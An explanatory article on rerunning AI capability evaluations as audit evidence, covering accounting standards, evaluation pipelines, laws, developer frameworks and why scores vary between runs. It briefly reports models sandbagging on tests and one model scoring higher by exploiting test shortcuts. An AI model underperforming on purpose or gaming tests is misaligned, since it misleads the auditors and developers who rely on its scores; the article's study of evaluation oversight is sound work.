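# Reperformance of AI capability evaluations as audit evidence

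## What reperformance is and what a capability evaluation consists of

Developers of advanced AI systems test their models before release, partly to find out whether the models can do dangerous things, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. These tests are called capability evaluations. The developer records a score and compares it with a threshold, a level of capability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a different decision. It then bases the release decision partly on that comparison. Holz complains in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026) that the results of evaluations on unreleased models remain largely inaccessible outside the laboratories that produce them.

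An auditor who wants to check a recorded score can try running the test again. Auditors call this reperformance, a term from accounting. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), defines it as the "independent execution of procedures or controls that were originally performed by company personnel".

### Reperformance among the audit procedures

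The same standard covers several other ways of gathering evidence. An audit of a small company that sells tinned food from a warehouse shows how they differ. In an inquiry, the auditor asks the credit manager why a large customer has not paid. In an observation, the auditor watches the warehouse staff count the stock. In an inspection, the auditor reads the invoice and delivery note behind a recorded sale. In a recalculation, the auditor checks the arithmetic on the stock sheet by multiplying the quantities by the unit costs and adding up the column again. In a reperformance, the auditor redoes the monthly reconciliation from the bank statement and cash ledger, then compares the result with the bookkeeper's.

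The PCAOB does not treat these procedures as equally good. Inquiry of company staff is never sufficient by itself. Observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and people may work differently when watched. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, which is the main reason reperformance looks attractive.

All five carry over to AI. An auditor can ask the evaluation team how many attempts the model had at each task, watch the engineers run a test, read the code and logs, recompute the average from the stored results, or obtain the model and run the test again. People easily confuse the last two. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of the measurements around one AI product, gives the example of a saving in computation calculated from two documented counts. Anyone can confirm the subtraction, but checking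 the counts themselves requires the logs behind them or a new experiment.

Two competent people who reconcile the same bank account for the same month should get the same figure, but competent runs of one AI evaluation often produce different figures. This happens because a model's outputs vary and because runs of "the same evaluation" can differ in many choices, any of which can change the score.

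### The parts of a capability evaluation

Verma (2026) argues in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on running and testing language models, that a score is a property of the whole evaluation pipeline, meaning the chain of steps that produced it, and never of the model alone.

A capability evaluation starts with a checkpoint, a saved version of a language model's weights. The weights are the very large set of numbers that make up the model, and training adjusts them gradually. Developers keep many checkpoints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions variants from later stages of training, internal research models and preview builds for partners, so one product name may cover several versions. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) warns that a model's name on a shared online service does not identify a fixed version either. Verma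 also counts a compressed copy of the weights, which stores each number less precisely to save memory, as a different checkpoint.

The next component is the task set, which consists of the questions or problems and the means of judging success, such as an answer key or a hidden file that the model has to find. Evaluators often use some tasks to tune their prompts and settings, then measure the model on others. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, develops methods for AI testing. Its *Best Practice* (2026) suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the reported score. An auditor needs to know which tasks the evaluators used for tuning, because a score on those tasks overstates the model's capability.

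The harness is the software around the model during the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists prompts, tools, control logic, memory and retries among its parts. For a multiple-choice test, the harness may do little more than paste in the question. It matters far more when the model works as an agent, meaning it runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. A harness that saves the agent's progress and retries failed actions may let the model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler setup.

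A capability evaluation also includes sampling settings, such as temperature. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The temperature, *T*, changes the probabilities before the draw. Each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 90 and 10, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 63 and 37. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but NAAIMES cautions that the output still varies somewhat because of how the computers process requests.

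The token budget limits how much the model may write, and it can decide the result. Verma gave one model, Qwen3-8B, the same 1,319 school mathematics problems under different limits. It scored 0.08 per cent when allowed 8 tokens per answer and 93.18 per cent when allowed 1,024. The first score is obviously suspect, but the 51.55 per cent it scored at 256 tokens could be mistaken for the score of a mediocre model, even though 59.2 per cent of the answers had run into the limit.

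Evaluators usually let the model attempt each task several times, because a single attempt may succeed or fail by luck. Each attempt produces a transcript, the stored record of what the model received, wrote and did. A scorer then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The scorer may be a program, a person or a second language model, and even a simple program requires choices about how to read an answer. Verma scored one stored set of answers to those mathematics problems with three programs that pick out the final number in different ways, and the scores ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 per cent.

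Aggregation combines the verdicts on single attempts into one figure. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of success on every task and makes five independent attempts at each. The average over all attempts will be about 20 per cent. If a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, a measure that evaluators call pass@5, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If at least three of the five attempts have to succeed, the expected score is about 6 per cent. The appropriate measure depends on how the model will be used. Pass@5 better describes what an attacker who can retry freely could achieve, while requiring three successes is more suitable for a company that wants a dependable assistant.

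Last, someone compares the score with the threshold. The threshold may be a test score, but often the policy describes a capability in words, and a person has to judge whether the model's score shows that it has that capability.

| Step | Record that an auditor should find |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Exact version or digital fingerprint of the weights; any compression; the provider, if the model ran on an outside service |
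| Task set | Version number, tasks and answer keys; which tasks served for tuning |
| Harness | Code, with the identifier of its exact version; prompt templates; list of tools |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and related settings; version of the software that ran the model |
| Token budget | The limit; the length of each answer; the share of answers that reached the limit |
| Repeated attempts | One transcript per attempt; a label for each run as debugging, tuning or final |
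| Scorer | Scoring code or marking guide; the scoring model's version and its own logs |
| Aggregation | Verdict on every attempt; the formula and the script that applied it |
| Threshold comparison | The policy in force on that date; the written decision and the name of whoever took it |

Most of these entries follow NAAIMES's advice to evaluators, and those on answer length follow Verma's. The row on thresholds goes beyond both. The labels on runs deserve more attention than they usually get, because without them an auditor cannot tell a final score from the best of six tries. An auditor may not find all of these entries. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

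### Four grades of rerun

"We ran it again" can mean several things, and they differ in what a match is worth.

In the strictest grade of reperformance, the auditor uses the same checkpoint, code and settings and expects identical outputs, token for token. A match over thousands of tokens would be hard to explain by chance, so it would be strong evidence that the auditor had the right model and settings. A mismatch may be only very weak evidence that either was wrong. Zhu and Zhang sent byte-identical requests to a model on a shared service on two successive days. Agreement was 0.78, below the 0.99 they had set in advance as the standard, although every recorded detail of the requests and responses looked in order. This was a hard case because the model had to rank ten items, and one changed token could alter the whole ranking. Still, an auditor who required identical text from such a service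 would end up accusing honest developers.

A more forgiving grade of reperformance keeps the settings but accepts new outputs. The auditor compares either overall scores or results task by task, and Verma treats the task-by-task comparison as a separate, more demanding test. Two runs can both score 70 per cent while solving rather different tasks. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), which deals with language models as research tools, proposes setting the acceptable margin before the rerun, for instance at two standard deviations either side of the original mean. This stops the auditor from adjusting the margin to fit the result. However, a noisier developer test produces a wider margin, which makes the audit check easier to pass.

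The auditor can also rebuild the method by writing a new harness and scorer from the developer's description and using them on the same model and tasks. This can catch a mistake in the developer's code, which a rerun with that code would repeat. But when the scores differ, it is unclear whether the developer made an error, the auditor made one, or the description left out something that mattered.

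In the loosest grade, the auditor tests the same claim with a different method. If a developer's question-and-answer test suggests that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, the auditor might have the model attempt an attack on a practice network. Strictly speaking, this is not reperformance, because company staff never carried out that procedure. It can provide good evidence about the claim but almost none about whether the recorded score was right.

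The international vocabulary of measurement maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, the same operators repeat the same procedure with the same measuring system, in the same place and within a short time. Under a *reproducibility condition*, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and the procedures may differ too. A developer who repeats a test on the same machines in one afternoon is therefore measuring repeatability. An auditor's rerun brings in a new operator and usually new machines, so it is closer to a test of reproducibility, whether the auditor keeps the developer's method or rebuilds it. The developer's own repeats may therefore understate how much an outsider's score can differ.

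Outside metrology, the terms are used less consistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A result now counts as reproduced when another team obtains it with the original team's materials, and as replicated when the other team develops its own. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as consistent results from studies that each gather their own data. It is not obvious how to classify an AI rerun with new outputs under the National Academies' definitions, because it is reproduction if the tasks are the data but replication if the model's answers are. Stating which conditions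 changed and which stayed the same, as JCGM advises, is more useful to a reader than either word.

### An accurate score and a supported claim

An auditor may want to know whether the recorded score is accurate, or whether it supports the safety claim the developer bases on it. A rerun mostly provides evidence about accuracy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), in which researchers audit their own study of language models, makes the general point that "Reproducibility is not validity."

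Verma's mathematics test shows that an accurate record can lead to a false conclusion. A developer using the 8-token limit might have recorded 0.08 per cent and concluded that its model could not do school mathematics. An auditor who repeated the test with the same limit would almost certainly get a score near zero and could truthfully report a match, even though the conclusion was wrong. A claim can also be right when the record is wrong, as when the recorded score is 12 per cent, the correct score is 14 and the threshold is 50.

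Financial auditors draw the same distinction between reliable and relevant evidence. The PCAOB requires both, and more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. By that reasoning, a hundred reruns of an unsuitable test are worth little more than one. Relevance also depends on whether a procedure is designed to detect overstatement or understatement. A company advertising its AI model has a motive to overstate what the model can do, while a company trying to show that its model stays below a danger threshold has a motive to understate it. The auditor of a safety claim should therefore worry most about scores that are too low.

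OpenAI names several reasons a score can come out too low. The harness may be too weak, the model may refuse the tasks because of its safety training, some tasks may be impossible to solve, or the model may recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores can also come out too high. When METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then read what the model had done and found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A rerun with the same scorer would probably have given a result near 13 hours again.

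### Who asks, and with what access

Internal auditors, who work for the developer but outside the evaluation team, can in principle have access to everything, including the weights, code, logs and the people who ran the test. Their difficulty is independence, since the PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above evidence from only inside the company.

Hired assessors' access depends on their contract. Brundage and colleagues outline four levels of assurance. At the first, assessors spend a few weeks to a few months with access to several checkpoints through an online interface, can switch off some safety filters, and mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. Reperformance begins at the second level, where assessors also see samples of the testing logs and rerun some internal evaluations "to verify they were conducted as described". Brundage and colleagues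 expect this to expose sloppy practice and the selective reporting of favourable results, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in evaluations that nobody sampled. The third level adds full access to the models' internals. The fourth would probably require governments to take part, and Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible when they wrote in January 2026.

Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have already tested models before release. What a public body can see depends on its agreement with the developer or on any law that gives it powers of inspection.

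The kind of access matters as much as the amount. An assessor who can query the model but lacks the developer's tasks and harness can run new tests that provide evidence about the safety claim, but cannot check the recorded score. An assessor who has only the logs can recalculate the score and look for mistakes that affected it, but cannot find out what the model would have done with a better harness or a larger budget.

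## What auditing standards, laws and company frameworks require

Financial auditors decide on every engagement whether to redo a company's work or read its records, and the PCAOB gives them detailed guidance on how to choose. The rules for AI evaluations are newer and looser, and mostly leave the choice to the auditor or the developer.

### Testing controls and company information

The strongest support for reperformance comes from the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal controls, which are the checks a company runs to keep its accounts accurate. *AS 2201* ranks four tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance.

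Suppose the manager of the tinned-food company has to compare every supplier's invoice with the delivery note before paying it. An auditor who inspects the invoices will find the manager's initials, which prove that she signed them but not that she compared anything. If the auditor repeats the comparison on 40 initialled invoices and finds two with the wrong quantity, the auditor has good reason to think the check is failing.

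The ranking in AS 2201 concerns controls rather than figures, so it does not prove that rerunning an AI evaluation is better than reading its logs. A control over an AI evaluation might require a second engineer to read a sample of failed attempts, looking for software faults, before anyone records the score. An auditor can reperform that control without access to the model, by reading the same transcripts and checking whether the engineer missed anything. AS 2201 therefore supports redoing the developer's checks more clearly than redoing its runs, and the checks are probably cheaper to redo.

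The PCAOB lists reperformance as one way to test whether a control operates as designed, but it lists only inquiry, observation and inspection for testing whether the design would work if everyone followed it. Rerunning an AI evaluation likewise does not test the evaluation's design. The PCAOB also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. An auditor who finds a scorer marking correct answers wrong can report that immediately, but finding no errors in ten tasks of a 500-task evaluation is weak evidence about the other 490.

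When auditors rely on information that the company produced, the PCAOB's AS 1105 requires them to test either the accuracy and completeness of the information or the company's controls over them. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. For example, an auditor given a list of overdue invoices can trace the entries back to the invoices and look for missing ones, or can test the system that generates the list and check who can alter it.

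An auditor could test the information in a recorded score by rerunning the evaluation or recalculating the result, and could test the controls by checking whether the software logs every run automatically, who can change the scoring code, and whether anyone can delete a run. Controls matter most for completeness. If a developer ran an evaluation six times and recorded only the lowest score, a rerun might well produce a score close enough to the recorded one to pass, and the auditor would find the other five runs only in the logs. If the controls are missing or don't work, for example because the evaluation team can overwrite its own logs, the auditor will need another source of evidence.

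If two sources of evidence conflict, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do the work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit. An auditor whose rerun disagrees with the recorded score therefore needs to investigate before concluding which score was wrong.

### A capability score as an accounting estimate

The nearest thing in accounting to a capability score is an estimate, which the PCAOB's *AS 2501* defines as a measurement that generally involves "subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty". Suppose customers owe the tinned-food company $200,000, and it expects never to receive 4 per cent of that. It records an allowance of $8,000 for bad debts. Nobody can confirm the $8,000 from a document the way they can confirm an invoice total by adding up the lines.

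A capability score is partly a count and partly an estimate. Given a fixed set of transcripts and a fixed scorer, the number of successes has one right answer, which an auditor can recalculate. But the developer uses the score to estimate what the model can do, and that estimate depends on choices such as the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts. The PCAOB asks auditors to identify significant assumptions, including those that are susceptible to manipulation or bias and those where a minor change can significantly alter the estimate. The token budget is an obvious candidate, as Verma's mathematics test showed.

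AS 2501 gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, and each has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Approach | For the bad-debt allowance | For a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Test the company's process | Check the list of debts, the method and the assumed 4 per cent | Inspect the tasks, harness, settings and scorer, and recalculate the score |
| Develop an independent expectation | Estimate the losses with the auditor's own data, assumptions or method | Test the same checkpoint, using the auditor's own harness or tasks where possible |
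| Use later events | See which customers have paid since the year end | Find out what people have since managed to do with the same model |

Auditors may use any of these approaches, alone or in combination, so the PCAOB does not require them to redo an estimate. A rerun resembles developing an independent expectation, though it may not be very independent. If auditors build their expectation from the company's own data, assumptions or methods, the PCAOB requires them to test those too. A rerun that uses the developer's tasks, harness and scorer takes almost everything from the developer. By the PCAOB's reasoning, a matching score would be weak evidence until the auditor had also inspected those parts.

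An auditor's expectation can be a range, but the range must include only reasonable outcomes. If an auditor's reruns scatter between 30 and 70 per cent, the auditor cannot treat a recorded score of 35 per cent as confirmed just because it falls within that range. The PCAOB also warns in *Audit Focus* that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Auditors could reduce this risk by finishing the rerun before looking at the recorded score.

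The comparison with accounting is weakest for later events. Whether a debt is bad usually becomes clear when the customer pays or fails to pay, but no comparable event settles a capability score. If nobody uses a model to build a weapon in the year after its release, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Later evidence is better for AI in one respect. The PCAOB cautions that conditions are more likely to have changed as time passes, but the weights in a stored checkpoint stay the same. If researchers get those weights to do something dangerous a year later, the model had that potential at release, although the researchers may have needed tools that the developer could not have had.

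Reperformance is more useful for capability scores than for most accounting estimates. An auditor cannot repeat last year's customer behavior to test an estimate, but one with access to the model checkpoint can collect as many new answers as the budget allows.

### Three ways to confirm a developer's evaluation

Accountants can judge an estimate against a financial reporting framework, but evaluators of advanced AI lack agreed technical standards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this lack of standards in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), a report on practices among its member AI developers. The Forum calls outside checks on a developer's own evaluations "confirmation" and divides them into replication testing, methodology review and holistic review.

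Replication testing means running key evaluations again. When risks are high and resources allow, assessors might rerun a whole set of evaluations with identical prompts and scoring. More commonly, they focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. The Forum gives the example of a model that falls just below a threshold for autonomous AI research. According to the Forum, replication often reveals mistakes in the original software, unnoticed biases in the scoring, or a model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

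The Forum admits that replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and that the results cannot match perfectly because a model's outputs vary. Assessors may also need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts, which the Forum says are often hard to get. Some test methods rely on trade secrets or on infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share.

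In a methodology review, assessors examine whether the evaluation measures what the developer says it measures, without running any tests. For instance, they might ask whether a cybersecurity exercise tests the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles, or whether questions about pathogens test anything beyond general microbiology. This can catch a flaw that a rerun would reproduce, but the Forum concedes that it cannot catch software errors or other faults that appear only when the test runs.

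A holistic review covers the whole argument from the test results to the release decision. Reviewers look for unstated assumptions, selective use of favourable data, and conclusions that treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The outcome depends partly on who the reviewers are. They work from documents, which describe what the developer intended and may not reflect what happened.

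The Forum's way of choosing results to rerun is sensible if the recorded scores are roughly right, but it is less effective at catching scores that are much too low. A developer with a poor harness might record 3 per cent against a threshold of 50. That result is far from the threshold and may not surprise anyone, so an assessor would rerun it only if it was critical to safety. The Forum also suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from critical thresholds. Yet a recorded 3 per cent can be at most 3 points too high but as much as 97 points too low. The PCAOB points out a similar asymmetry in company accounts, where an overstatement generally cannot exceed the recorded amount but an understatement can. It also forbids auditors to project results from hand-picked items onto the rest, so reproducing the three scores closest to the threshold would provide no evidence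 about the scores that nobody reran.

### What the law asks for

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring an outside check. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires some developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. A developer qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

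The Act does not require the auditor to rerun an evaluation. The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the Act does not define. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but whether that includes the use of a model is debatable. The drafters seem to have expected the auditor to read documents, since a developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

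An auditor could still argue for rerunning an evaluation. The section under audit requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who doubts a published result could test the model to find out whether the summary is misleading. The audit report must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, and the developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions, so readers should usually be able to tell whether the auditor reran any evaluations.

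California and New York, the two states with laws comparable to Illinois's, do not require an independent audit, according to both *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). California does require large developers to publish a safety framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

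The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). That clause does not require evaluators to rerun the developer's tests, so an evaluator could satisfy it with entirely new tests and never look at the developer's recorded score.

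Short access periods are another obstacle. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper adds that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to adapt their methods or repeat failed tests.

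### What developers have promised

If a developer promised in its safety framework to allow reruns, the promise could have legal force, because California can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks and Illinois will be able to do so too. The promises made so far are weak. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, one of which was whether third parties replicate the developer's capability evaluations. Anthropic scored highest on that criterion with 50 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 25 per cent. Both left themselves free to decide whether to involve outsiders.

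All twelve developers scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. No framework therefore guaranteed that the public would hear about a rerun that contradicted a recorded score. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and acknowledge that a developer may do more in practice than it promises.

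The frameworks' wording is also hedged. In their 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 commitment to work with third parties on independent evaluations "when available and feasible". Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2026 frameworks both provide for external evaluations "as appropriate". All three companies are referring to external evaluation in general, which need not include checking the developer's own results.

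The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting these assessments with how developers monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and whether models behave as intended. Their initial list does not include recorded capability scores. Still, an evaluator with this access could inspect an evaluation pipeline far more thoroughly than one who can only query the model from outside.

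### Proposed levels of assurance and access

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits. They recommend the first, at which auditors run their own tests, as the baseline for advanced AI generally. For the companies closest to the state of the art, their near-term goal is the second level, at which auditors also reproduce a sample of the developer's evaluations. They estimate, very loosely, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more.

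At the second level, auditors would also look for statistical signatures of the models, to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company has released. Without this check, the results could match even if the auditors had tested the wrong model. They would also read release checklists and decision records, and could then report that they had reproduced the evaluations and that the company had followed its release procedure.

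The third and fourth levels mostly add better records and closer surveillance. Auditors would monitor models continuously, use cryptographic methods to establish where logs came from, and eventually make unannounced inspections. These levels are meant to detect deliberate deception. Reruns are a limited defence against that, because a company willing to falsify a log could also give the auditor a doctored model.

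In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level specifies what kind of access evaluators have to the model and how much information they get about the developer's own evaluations.

| Access level | Access to the model | Information about internal evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending prompts and reading outputs | Brief assertions, for example yes-or-no answers about results |
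| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of tokens, and the ability to train the model further | Description of the method, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal workings | Full reports, including methods, thresholds and results, and transcripts |

An evaluator at AL1 could not check a recorded score because they would have no description of how the developer obtained it. At AL2, the evaluator would have a description and could try to rebuild the method from it. The evaluator would get the transcripts needed to recalculate the score only at AL3. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 corresponds to what the EU Code calls "best practice", the least demanding of its three standards for appropriate access. If they are right, a developer could meet that standard without giving outsiders enough information to reperform anything.

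They also argue that replication depends on stable access, meaning that evaluators can still use the same version of a model after the developer updates it. The Illinois Act does not provide for this. It requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as they offer the model and for five years afterwards, but it sets no retention period for the checkpoint.

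## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation: why scores differ between runs

No law or company framework guarantees an auditor access to the developer's exact checkpoint, tasks, harness and settings. Even with all of them, a rerun will usually produce different text from the original run, and often a different score. Some of this variation is deliberate, because sampling at temperatures above zero is random. But outputs also vary at temperature zero, and that variation starts with rounding.

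### From a rounding error to a failed task

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which the computer rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which it rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which it also rounds down to 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer for these three numbers, though other sums can still differ in the last digit.

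A language model sums many long lists of numbers to produce one token. To save time, the chip splits each list into parts, sums the parts in parallel and combines the results. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software uses different routines, called kernels, for large and small batches. Each user's data stays separate, but the size of the batch partly determines how the chip groups the additions.

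The type of chip, the number of chips sharing the model and the history of the request also affect how a server groups its sums. For example, a server groups them differently if it reads 150 tokens at once than if it reads 100 and writes the other 50 itself (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Detent*).

Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argue in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that the variation arises mainly because batch size changes with the load on a server. They argue that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, previously a common explanation, is usually not the cause. Chips other than GPUs, the graphics processors that run most language models, have the same problem.

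Most rounding errors are too small to affect the text, but they can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On different hardware or with a different batch size, the same model gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. At temperature zero, the model therefore wrote "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

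*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured these shifts in probability on four small models, using NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The shifts were largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. They were about the same size in all four models. Fu and colleagues suggest that some models give steadier results because they have fewer close choices between tokens or write shorter answers.

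Once one token differs between two runs, the model continues from a different text in each. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to a small open model one at a time, then sent them again while the server was busy. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then quickly diverged.

When a model works as an agent, a different word can lead to a different action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two runs in which a model had to add a feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Both runs used a temperature of zero, and their first 93 tokens were identical. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong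 place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

### Making the computation independent of the batch

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 completions of the same prompt at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. When they replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

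The fixed order slows computation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5 per cent in Thinking Machines Lab's test. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, added a similar mode within weeks and cut the average slowdown to 34 per cent. In one of their tests, 50 trials produced 18 distinct outputs in the ordinary mode and one in the new mode. They also let users set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that outputs can repeat exactly even at temperatures above zero. vLLM, a rival program, also has a batch-independent mode.

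The slowdown is a particular problem on shared servers. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of eleven needed repeatable output, SGLang's speed fell from 931 tokens a second to 415, because all eleven had to use the slower kernels. Their own system generates tokens with the fast kernels, rechecks them in a fixed order and regenerates from the first mismatch, so most of the slowdown falls on the requests that need repeatable output. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the modes built into SGLang and vLLM. The slowdown is therefore becoming a weak reason not to run an important evaluation this way.

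A bigger worry for an auditor is that a "deterministic" setting may not produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing, bit for bit, the raw numbers used to compute a model's token probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four configurations of the two programs failed some comparisons of every kind. When only the batch changed, between 40 and 103 of 296 comparisons failed, depending on the configuration. Many such mismatches would leave the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues do not call them bugs. But before demanding identical text, an auditor should run a few dozen prompts on the model in question under different loads to see whether identical text is possible.

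Xin and colleagues' method guarantees that two runs will match only if both use the same model, settings, software and chips, and split the model across the same number of chips.

Their experiment with the 1,319 school mathematics problems that Verma also used suggests what an auditor would see without such a mode. They ran the problems at temperature zero under three levels of load, keeping everything else the same. One model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent because roughly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. An auditor comparing text would have found discrepancies on 60 per cent of the problems, while one comparing overall scores would have found almost no difference.

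### How far scores move on different hardware

Scores on school mathematics vary little between runs because the test has many problems and the model solves nearly all of them. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on harder tests. They used temperature zero and 12 settings, covering every combination of two types of NVIDIA chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of the 12 scores, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is a competition paper with 30 problems, and MATH500 has 500.

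| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 9.15-point variation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives them more chances to reach a close choice and more text in which its effects can grow. The first DeepSeek model produced diverging text on more than 90 per cent of MATH500 problems in the 16-bit format, against 2.2 per cent in the 32-bit format. A developer who repeats a test on only one set of machines will miss any of this variation that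 comes from the chips.

Using 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the memory and time that the model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the calculations in 32, which is nearly as stable as full 32-bit operation and needs 34 per cent less memory. Unlike batch-independent kernels, higher precision also helps when the auditor has different chips from the developer. However, if the developer recorded a score from a 16-bit run, an auditor's 32-bit score will vary less between runs but may still differ from the recorded one.

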